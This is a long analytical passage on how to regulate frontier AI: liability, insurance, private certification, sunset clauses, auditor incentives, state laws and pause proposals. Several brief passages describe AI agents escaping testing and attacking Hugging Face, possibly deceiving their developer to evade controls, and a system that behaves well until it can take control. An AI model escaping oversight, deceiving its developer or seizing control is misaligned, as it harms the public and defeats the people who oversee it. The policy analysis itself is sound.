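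Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $200 million in lost sales and earns it $150 million in goodwill from customers, staff and investors. On those figures it should not delay. Now suppose the delay also reduces by five percentage points the chance of a law that would cost the company $2 billion. That is worth another $100 million, so the company delays. The pause would look voluntary to an observer, but it would not have happened in a country where no law was possible. Anthropic asks for regulation, so it may care less about avoiding a law than about earning the credibility to influence one.

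The timing of Anthropic's decisions gives this reading some support. Anthropic weakened its promise in February and had decided on the training delay by 26 October, the date Tech Trenches gives for the listing documents that disclosed it. By then Congress had the FRONTIER Act before it and several investigations were under way. But the Democrats had not yet won control of Congress, and there was already some threat in February. Transformer reported a poll of 6,799 likely voters in closely contested places, who strongly preferred AI guardrails to either a ban or no regulation, though the pollster belongs to a group that campaigns for guardrails. The danger had also grown by October, so a company that cared only about safety might have changed course after the summer's incidents whatever Congress did.

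Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is the best counterexample, because most of the delay came before the summer's threats. But the example depends on Amodei's account, and Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

Critics of regulation could accept all this and argue that the threat of a law is enough, because it makes companies behave better and spares the public the harms of a captured agency. That would be a good outcome if it lasted, but companies will stop responding to a threat that governments never carry out. Fear of lawsuits also works only if courts can make companies pay damages.

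Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay beyond January, when the new Congress starts work, if its safety work falls short. If the prospect of legislation fades and Anthropic still waits, especially with a rival about to overtake it, that would be much stronger evidence that companies can restrain themselves.

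## Can liability, insurance or private certification replace a regulator?

If AI companies are careful mainly because they fear new laws, critics of those laws need another way to keep developers careful. The three main candidates are lawsuits, insurance and private certification. By Demsetz's standard, each deserves the same scrutiny as a government agency.

### What customers can punish

Companies have a reason to provide some safety even without liability, insurance, certification or a regulator, because customers avoid products that let them down. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety this incentive produces. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee the firm will pay. The firms can add their own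 safety training before they compete for customers. If the language model gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost and the developer loses nothing directly.

In this model, the competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The developer may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer could save ten agencies $3 million each by spending $20 million on safety. If it can recover only half of that $30 million through higher fees, it gets back $15 million and won't spend the money. The agencies would be willing as a group to cover the $5 million shortfall, but each negotiates with the developer separately.

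In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce safety spending, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that a weak standard could. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A very strict standard can still reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

The model covers accidents, such as rude answers or unqualified advice, that a developer can make rarer by collecting more training data. It leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike, that none can use AI to drive out its competitors, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. So the model supports relying on customers only for ordinary failures. An escaped AI system may harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

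### Making the company pay

Tort law lets people sue a company for harm it wrongly causes them. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage to strangers, and a $3 million precaution would remove the risk. If nobody can sue, the developer saves $3 million by skipping the precaution. If courts would make it pay for all the damage, its expected bill without the precaution is $5 million, so it takes the precaution. No official has to tell the developer which precaution to take, and it can use what it knows about its own systems to choose.

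The liability rule determines what a court has to know. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the standard Amodei prefers, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court applying negligence must decide what care was reasonable, which can be as hard for a jury as for an agency.

Under either rule, a company can lose no more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), where "judgment-proof" means unable to pay for the full harm one might cause. For example, a developer worth $1.5 trillion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm would create an expected harm of $100 billion, but its expected liability would be only $15 billion. A safety measure that removed the risk for $20 billion would save society $80 billion in expectation, but the developer would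 lose $5 billion in expectation by paying for it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra after smaller accidents to account for the larger harm they risked. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion. A court could add punitive damages of $10 billion, one thousandth of the larger figure, and a large developer could pay that. This would make companies take near misses seriously. But the jury would have to estimate the probability, and an estimate of one in 100,000 would reduce the penalty to $100 million.

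Courts have public choice problems too. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 1999 that American courts made larger awards against out-of-state businesses where judges ran in partisan elections. Such judges can please local voters at the expense of businesses elsewhere. Trial lawyers lobby for broad liability, while manufacturers and insurers lobby for limits on it. In 1957 Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies, which in effect made them judgment-proof above the cap. AI companies could lobby for a similar cap.

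Ball adds that only about half the compensation in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. He says plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, and gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. Someone harmed by a business using Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, regardless of who was most at fault. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order accidents happened.

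These are good reasons to expect courts to make mistakes, but a court, unlike a licensing agency, can't forbid a model merely because a competitor or a threatened profession asks it to. Somebody has to show that they were harmed or are about to be.

### When insurance makes companies safer

By some estimates, insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, so liability works largely through insurance. Insurance can make companies more careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its clients, leaving them with part of each loss, and charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the carelessness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but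 would presumably gain from a law requiring AI developers to buy insurance.

Insurance has the most room to improve safety when the danger is a rare disaster that hits strangers, because customers do little to discipline the company. Insurers also work harder on a few large policies than on thousands of small ones. Insurers that specialise in one industry do best, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. For example, the insurer of America's nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and bases its prices partly on the results.

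Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags, a campaign that Bruce Yandle studied. In his terms, they were bootleggers whose profits depended on fewer people getting hurt. But an insurer can also save money by helping its client escape blame. Trout cites cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damning information after a breach. Clear, strict liability makes that strategy less useful, because the company must pay whether or not it was careless.

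Compulsory insurance has worked in the oil industry. After Texas made oil and gas producers carry insurance against the cost of their pollution, some small producers left the industry, mostly ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell (Boomhower 2019). So when a rule drives out small firms, that can be part of how it works, and isn't always a sign that large firms have captured it.

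The 2025 article finds that the judgment-proof problem is not the main one for large AI developers, although many people expect insurance to help mainly by solving it, as Trout had previously argued. The article tests whether these developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Several startups probably could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, which is less than it raised from its stock market listing in November 2026, so it would now pass the test.

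AI developers seem to have several reasons to spend too little on safety. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can use the results without paying for them. A developer racing for market share puts off work that pays only if it prevents a disaster. A terrible accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of that loss. The company that builds fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most. An insurer that covered several developers could pay for shared research and would have reason to think about disasters its clients prefer to ignore.

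The finding about judgment-proofness depends heavily on the $20 billion. Suppose again that a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing each of these harms:

| Possible harm | Expected harm | Expected liability | Would the developer spend a fifth of the expected harm to remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Yes |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | No |
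| Human extinction | Beyond any price | Nothing | Lawsuits give it no reason to |

Insurance hardly changes the second row. If the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, its expected liability would rise from $15 billion to $15.2 billion. Insurance can't help with the third row, since nobody would be left to claim.

Trout accepts that commercial insurers cannot cover extinction, but expects that work to prevent smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for AI agents that break out of their tests, since a small escape and a large one may have the same cause. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, because insurers would have no smaller claims to learn from. Insurers also do badly with dangers they have not imagined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable cover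 for terrorism disappeared until the government intervened.

Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear without a law. Current policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts or the failure of critical infrastructure, and confident founders tend to buy too little coverage. Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophes. Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurer they owned outright, and ideally a single mutual insurer would cover the few largest companies.

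A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so the leading developers would own the body that set safety terms for everyone it covered. A new competitor that could not legally operate without cover would need those developers' approval, a problem that critics of Amodei's plan should recognize. Officials could require the mutual to accept all qualified applicants, but they would then have to decide who was qualified. Trout does not compare the scheme in depth with a licensing agency, so the article can't show that insurance would do better.

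### Paying for the apocalypse in advance

Nate Soares's "apocalypse insurance" is meant to deal with extinction by having a developer pay everyone whose life it puts at risk, before any disaster, enough to make the risk acceptable to them. The developer could afford this if the danger were tiny, and everyone could gain, but if the danger were large it could not pay and would have to stop or find a safer method.

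One objection, mostly about the name, is that this is not insurance, because nobody pools risks or files claims for losses, and the payment works like a tax on danger. Trout has elsewhere suggested a similar scheme, in which the government charges developers premiums for uninsurable disasters and can spend the money on safety.

Setting the price is harder. One reader took the forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, ignoring the value of human life. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the bill for all AI companies came to about $100 billion a year. That is $12.50 for each person on Earth, which few people would accept as compensation for their share of the risk. At a 10% risk, the same method gives about $2.6 trillion a year, so whoever chose the probability would decide whether the industry survived.

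Some people would also refuse any sum. A rich person gains little from another million dollars and may not accept a serious risk of death for it. If everyone must agree, one refusal stops the project, and Coase's bargaining costs become unlimited. If the government sets the price instead, it decides how much danger people must accept, much as a licensing agency would.

Another reader noticed that a developer could get around the scheme by offering people a slightly larger share of the wealth that its future AI would create. On paper this offer could be worth far more than $100 billion a year, yet the developer would carry on as before. Soares replied that he was making a moral point, not proposing a workable policy. He wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown because he doubts that anything like apocalypse insurance could be organised.

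### Competing certifiers

Ball's plan is closer to something a legislature could pass. It works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private certifiers. They need technical and legal expertise and must show that they are independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose any certifier, or none.
3. The certifier audits its developers once a year and can withdraw a certificate.
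4. Victims cannot sue a certified developer in tort over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the certifiers too. If it finds that one has ignored violations, it can revoke that certifier's licence, and all the certifier's clients lose their protection.

The idea comes largely from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must hire a private regulator of their choice, and the government sets the results that regulators must achieve. Ball would make the scheme voluntary and would not set such targets until there is more evidence about accidents. He hopes competition will keep costs down and encourage certifiers to invent better tests, perhaps with the help of AI.

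He defends the legal protection by comparing AI developers to telephone companies, which nobody sues when a fraudster uses their lines. AI will have so many uses, he argues, that its developers can't answer for everything people do with it. But he also notes that telephone and electricity companies are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their customers gave up some lawsuits and got a regulator in exchange, so the value of a similar bargain for AI depends on the quality of the certifier.

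The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks a company should probably be liable if a model escapes during testing and defrauds strangers. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, and certification would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face.

Companies with few assets also have little reason to join the scheme. A startup worth $50 million gains hardly anything from protection against a $1 billion lawsuit, because bankruptcy already limits its losses. The scheme would mostly attract large developers, the companies that lawsuits deter most effectively, and might leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

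### The example of the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show how competing private certifiers can fail. They tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, but the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency, so an agency that is too strict can lose business. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that more competition made ratings worse. As a third agency, Fitch, won more business, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

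Ball expects developers to look for the easiest certifier, and he intends the shared loss of protection in his fifth step to stop them. A careful company would avoid a lax certifier because it could lose its own protection if another client had an accident.

This works only if a developer expects to lose more by choosing a lax certifier than it saves. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $50 million a year and the legal protection is worth $2 billion to it. If choosing that certifier raises the yearly chance of losing the protection by two percentage points, the expected loss is $40 million and the developer is still better off choosing it, but at three points the loss rises to $60 million and exceeds the savings. The commission therefore has to catch lax certifiers fairly often, and before a disaster reveals them.

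The commission might also hesitate to punish a popular certifier. If four of the five largest developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. American regulators could withdraw official recognition from credit rating agencies, but the three largest kept theirs after 2008. A president might instead threaten a certifier to punish one of its clients. Ball tries to limit political interference by giving the commission no broad power to write rules and letting it judge certifiers only on their technical ability. This gives lobbyists less to ask for than a licensing agency would, although they would still care who sat on the commission.

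Staffing certifiers is also difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may own their shares. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. Stricter limits would reduce the number of experts a certifier can hire.

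California has moved towards private oversight with two bills signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 closely resembled Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or damaged property. AB 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Bills can change a great deal before they are signed, so the final SB 813 may not contain the legal defence, its most important part. The defence would give developers a reason beyond reputation to join a voluntary scheme, but it would also take away some victims' right to sue and rely on the certifiers to make up for that loss.

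## How can AI rules be written to resist capture and expansion?

The state agency or private certifier that checks AI developers gets its power from a law, and legislators can write that law to guard against capture and mission creep. Most safeguards, however, make one kind of government failure less likely and another more likely.

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the heaviest duties in Illinois start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

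### Laws that expire

A sunset clause is the most direct answer to the ratchet effect, because it ends an emergency power on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in "Temporary Legislation" (2007) that legislators should normally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. They can then act early, watch the results and decide again with better information.

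Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system, and since 1977 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others.

Expiry dates also give politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to renew several agencies, including the state medical board, to force a special session where he could pass a law on which toilets transgender people may use. The toilet law failed and the medical board was renewed, but an opponent of AI regulation could use a safety agency's renewal as leverage in the same way.

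Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government demand business records in terrorism investigations. Congress originally set it to expire at the end of 2005. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Hardly any voter knew about this until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013, and by then Congress had renewed the power several times. After the leak, the expiry date did help. The power lapsed in June 2015, and Congress revived it a day later in a law that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, over 14 years after its original end date.

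Each renewal is also a chance for lobbying. The economist Fred McChesney pointed out in 1987 that politicians can profit by threatening a costly law and accepting donations to drop it, which he called rent extraction. Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, so companies had to lobby for it every few years.

Suppose a testing rule costs an AI company $50 million a year. Blocking a permanent rule would save the company $500 million over ten years, while blocking a two-year rule would save it only $100 million, so it has less reason to fight the first vote on a temporary rule. But a two-year rule needs four renewals to last the decade, and each one gives the company another chance to defeat it and legislators another chance to ask for money. Safety campaigners have to win every renewal, and if each has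 an 80% chance of passing, the rule has only a 41% chance of surviving all four.

Voters rarely reward preparedness, so a safety law is most likely to lapse when nobody is thinking about a disaster. A legislature could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on the power to block models while making the duty to report test results permanent.

### Naming the harms

A narrow mandate, limited to particular dangers, gives an agency less to offer professions and industries that want protection from AI, and it gives courts a specific text to hold officials to. The breadth of the wording mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where the government won only under the broader of two supply chain laws.

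The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
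- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. New York and Illinois copied the definition. This spares developers from complying with three different ones, but any danger that California's drafters overlooked is now absent from all three laws.

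These laws don't cover some serious dangers. If an AI system commits 10,000 separate frauds of $1 million each, the total loss is $10 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity, so they don't protect citizens from a president who uses AI to watch them legally.

It is harder to say whether SB 53 would require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. The law covers the development and internal use of models, which the EU's rules may not, but developers have to report only a "critical safety incident". The attack killed nobody and probably did much less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. A definition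 narrow enough to stop officials from extending the rules to copyright may therefore also exclude this attack, which is the best warning anyone has had.

Legislators can also widen a narrow law later. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the cases in *Law Proofing the Future*, began in the 1980s as a law mainly about government and bank computers. Congress extended it until it covered almost any computer connected to the internet, and the Supreme Court narrowed it only in 2021.

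New York's law covers a narrow subject but grants more open-ended powers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state financial regulator's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which must contain whatever information the new AI office requires. Developers have to file the statement but don't need permission to operate. However, if the office kept adding questions and treated incomplete answers as no filing at all, it could turn the statement into something close to a licence.

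### Publishing what companies know

Disclosure helps with both capture and the knowledge problem because it lets outsiders check a company's claims and ask why officials ignored a warning. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and reports.

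Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about a fifth. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues reanalysed the case with more data and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness; an earlier salmonella outbreak had made the fall look like an effect of the grades. A restaurant grade is far easier to use than a report on an AI model, which may run to hundreds of pages. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should at least help researchers compare companies.

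Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymous totals, so outsiders could hardly tell if the state received ten alarming reports and did nothing. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have to leave out useful details to keep the reports anonymous. Section 215 shows the danger, since secrecy prevented voters from judging a power that Congress repeatedly renewed.

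SB 53 also fines a company for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises more credible but gives the company a reason to promise little. A company may drop a promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not stop a developer from abandoning a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Employees can reveal what companies leave out. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. Other employees must rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* supports a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go directly to a federal court if the department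 had not decided within 180 days. This would prevent officials friendly to the company from delaying the case indefinitely, though they could still issue a poor decision just before the deadline.

### Which companies to cover

All three state laws place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue condition spares startups the fixed costs that would favour large companies. It also makes the laws depend less on a compute threshold that may become outdated.

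Winter and Bullock give an example of how quickly a rule about models can become outdated. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. It can also be unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, which has caused confusion under the EU's AI Act. A rule about companies avoids some of these problems.

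SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, which prevents the simplest way of splitting a company to get under the revenue threshold. A greater weakness is that a research company with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell might train the most dangerous model in the world without counting as a large developer. Anthropic's June framework would include that company, because a developer qualifies through either AI revenue or research spending. Under SB 53, a fast-growing company also escapes the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passes the threshold.

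Someone has to keep these numbers up to date. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", because an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can pass a law. But *Law Proofing the Future* argues that agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they often stop updating formal rules and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to challenge. Companies also have a reason to lobby an agency that decides whom to regulate. California chose a compromise in which its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that tell a company before training whether the law will apply. This limits officials' discretion, but updates will be slow if legislators are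 busy.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest.

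However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a client, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost the auditor $2 million in expected income for the next year alone, even though its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that the factories met the legal limits. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and that the factories polluted less. AI auditors would have a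 harder job, because a model's danger is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But the experiment is good evidence for the system of rating and assigning evaluators that, according to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in June. Lobbyists would then target whoever assigns the evaluators.

Winter and Bullock distinguish between checking whether a company's safety policy is good enough and checking whether the company follows it. Illinois mainly requires auditors to check that a developer complies with the law and its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The audit provisions entitle state officials only to a redacted copy of the report, so the regulator may know less than the auditor the company hired.

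Funding rules can protect the regulator itself. New York will divide the costs of running its AI office among the large developers, so the office should not run short of money when legislators lose interest, as the American AI testing centre has. A company also cannot punish the office by refusing to pay, because the charges are compulsory. But this arrangement gives the office less reason to keep its costs down, which was Niskanen's worry about bureaus.

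### Seats for the other side

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that capture comes in degrees and that good design can often limit it. One method is to appoint a permanent representative for groups that usually stay unorganised. Some American states, for example, fund an office to argue for consumers before the insurance regulator, and Daniel Schwarcz finds some evidence in his chapter that such programmes help. A similar office for AI could challenge a company's risk assessment without waiting for millions of people to organise.

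SB 53 does something similar in a small way. The consortium planning California's public computing cluster has 14 members, including three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. But the consortium has no authority over dangerous models and dissolves once it submits its report. The law requires officials only to consider advice from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies on the definitions of frontier models and developers.

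Reserved seats also attract groups with interests of their own. A union may care more about jobs than about engineered viruses, and a professional association may want to keep AI out of its members' work. Foreigners and children are among those with the most at stake in preventing extinction, but no organisation can easily claim to represent them. A small advocate's office limited to catastrophic risk would probably do better than a large board with a seat for every group that asks for one.

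### Powers that wait for a finding

A law can also give an agency a strong power but forbid its use until the agency makes a finding specified in the law, for instance that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. This limits mission creep because officials cannot block a model merely because they dislike its answers. It also avoids restricting models that turn out to be harmless.

The standard of evidence for blocking a model determines which mistakes officials make. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If an agency runs two independent tests and both must flag a model, it wrongly blocks 1% of safe models and misses 36% of dangerous ones. If a flag from either test is enough, it wrongly blocks 19% of safe models and misses 4% of dangerous ones.

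A trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for danger. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests a remedy based on banking rules that make riskier banks hold more capital. A model with little independent testing would face tighter controls, such as limits on its access to tools and networks. An hour of testing would count for more if the tester was independent and could examine the model's internals. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing through an ordinary outside connection would count as at most 200. A company could not escape controls by testing less or by limiting testers' access.

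Mehta's scheme would start as a voluntary pilot for models used inside companies. Controls would tighten when a model crossed a threshold announced in advance, and the regulator would have to discuss a public index of how fast capabilities were rising. The regulator would still have discretion, which leaves room for lobbying. Mehta acknowledges that the American rules for naming systemically important financial institutions change with politics. Officials tightened them in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

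### The four sets of rules

| Safeguard | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry or review | No expiry date; yearly advice on definitions | Yearly report may propose changes, from 2028 | Yearly report may propose changes, from 2029 | Criteria reviewed at least yearly |
| Harms covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Same | Same | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds these up |
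| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research |
| Published documents | Safety framework and model reports | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit | Safety framework, model reports and a risk report every six months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
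| Outside evaluators | Company describes how it uses them | Same | Yearly audit from 2028; company chooses the auditor | At least one, with a rating and assignment system |
| Other voices | Public can report incidents; several groups advise on definitions | Public can report incidents | Public can report incidents | Whistleblower protections |
| Power over a dangerous model | None | None, but large developers need a current filing | None | Agency may block or withdraw it |

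The state laws give officials little power worth capturing, but also little power to stop a disaster. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine it up to $3 million for each violation after the first, an amount that a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every half hour. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports the same limits in Illinois as in New York.

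Anthropic supported all three state laws. By June, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough, because the company's Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed a regulator modeled on the FAA. The FAA is a precedent for inspection before release, but it also let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Anthropic's framework gives officials the most power, so it needs safeguards most. It rightly bans financial ties between evaluators and developers, but its yearly review is weaker than a sunset clause, because officials keep the power to block models even if nobody acts on the review.

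### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", under which governments would postpone most restrictions but spend heavily on the ability to impose them. They want governments to collect information about frontier models, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft. They would also give the American testing centre a permanent basis in law and set up a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

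They worry much less about wasting money than about slowing innovation. They argue that if advanced AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can be worth the money. Their example of a cheap measure is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

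They also answer the objection that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They concede that this might lead to premature regulation, but think crippling the regulator is a poor way to prevent it. Most of their proposals concern knowledge rather than coercion, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, citing the government's treatment of Anthropic. They also want to forbid officials from using AI systems that agree to carry out illegal orders.

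This is a sensible answer to mission creep but a weaker one to neglect, because governments are least likely to pay for expertise in the quiet years when Winter and Bullock want them to build it. Winter and Bullock also rely partly on White House oversight to prevent abuse, yet the White House may be the source of it. Asterisk's essay is more cautious on this point and suggests placing some expertise outside the executive branch, by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and giving state attorneys general technical help. It acknowledges that spreading authority could also slow down a later government with a good policy.

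*Law Proofing the Future* proposes avoiding these design problems by relying on general laws against fraud, injury and theft. These laws offer less to capture because they don't single out an industry. But they protect poorly against a disaster after which nobody could sue.

### Is a pause harder to capture?

Kokotajlo took almost the opposite view from Winter and Bullock in the comments under Tabarrok's post. He preferred some detailed proposals on their merits but thought them "more complicated and easily corrupted" than a pause. Standards based on testing have to define a dangerous capability, an adequate safeguard and a qualified evaluator, and a lobbyist can weaken any of these definitions without attracting much attention. A ban on training models above a certain size has fewer definitions to weaken, and voters can understand an exemption from it.

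One commenter, Rudi C, feared a "selective pause" that stopped ordinary developers while powerful organisations carried on. Kokotajlo replied that most campaigners wanted a pause that bound the leading companies, but he didn't expect a real one because he thought those companies were too powerful. A pause is a simple rule, which makes it hard to weaken quietly but may also make it hard to enact.

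Simple rules can still acquire exceptions. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005 because the pesticide damages the ozone layer. The treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses, and California's strawberry growers kept getting them until 2016. The exemptions shrank over time and the ozone layer is recovering, so the ban worked despite them.

An exemption from an AI pause would be worth far more than one for strawberries. If four of the five leading developers have to stop, the fifth can take the lead. A company might ask to continue for military work or safety research, and either request could sound reasonable to a legislator. One large exemption could also defeat the purpose of the pause, because a single dangerous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Legislators who choose a pause because it is simple would therefore need to refuse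 exemptions for training above the limit, including for their own armed forces.
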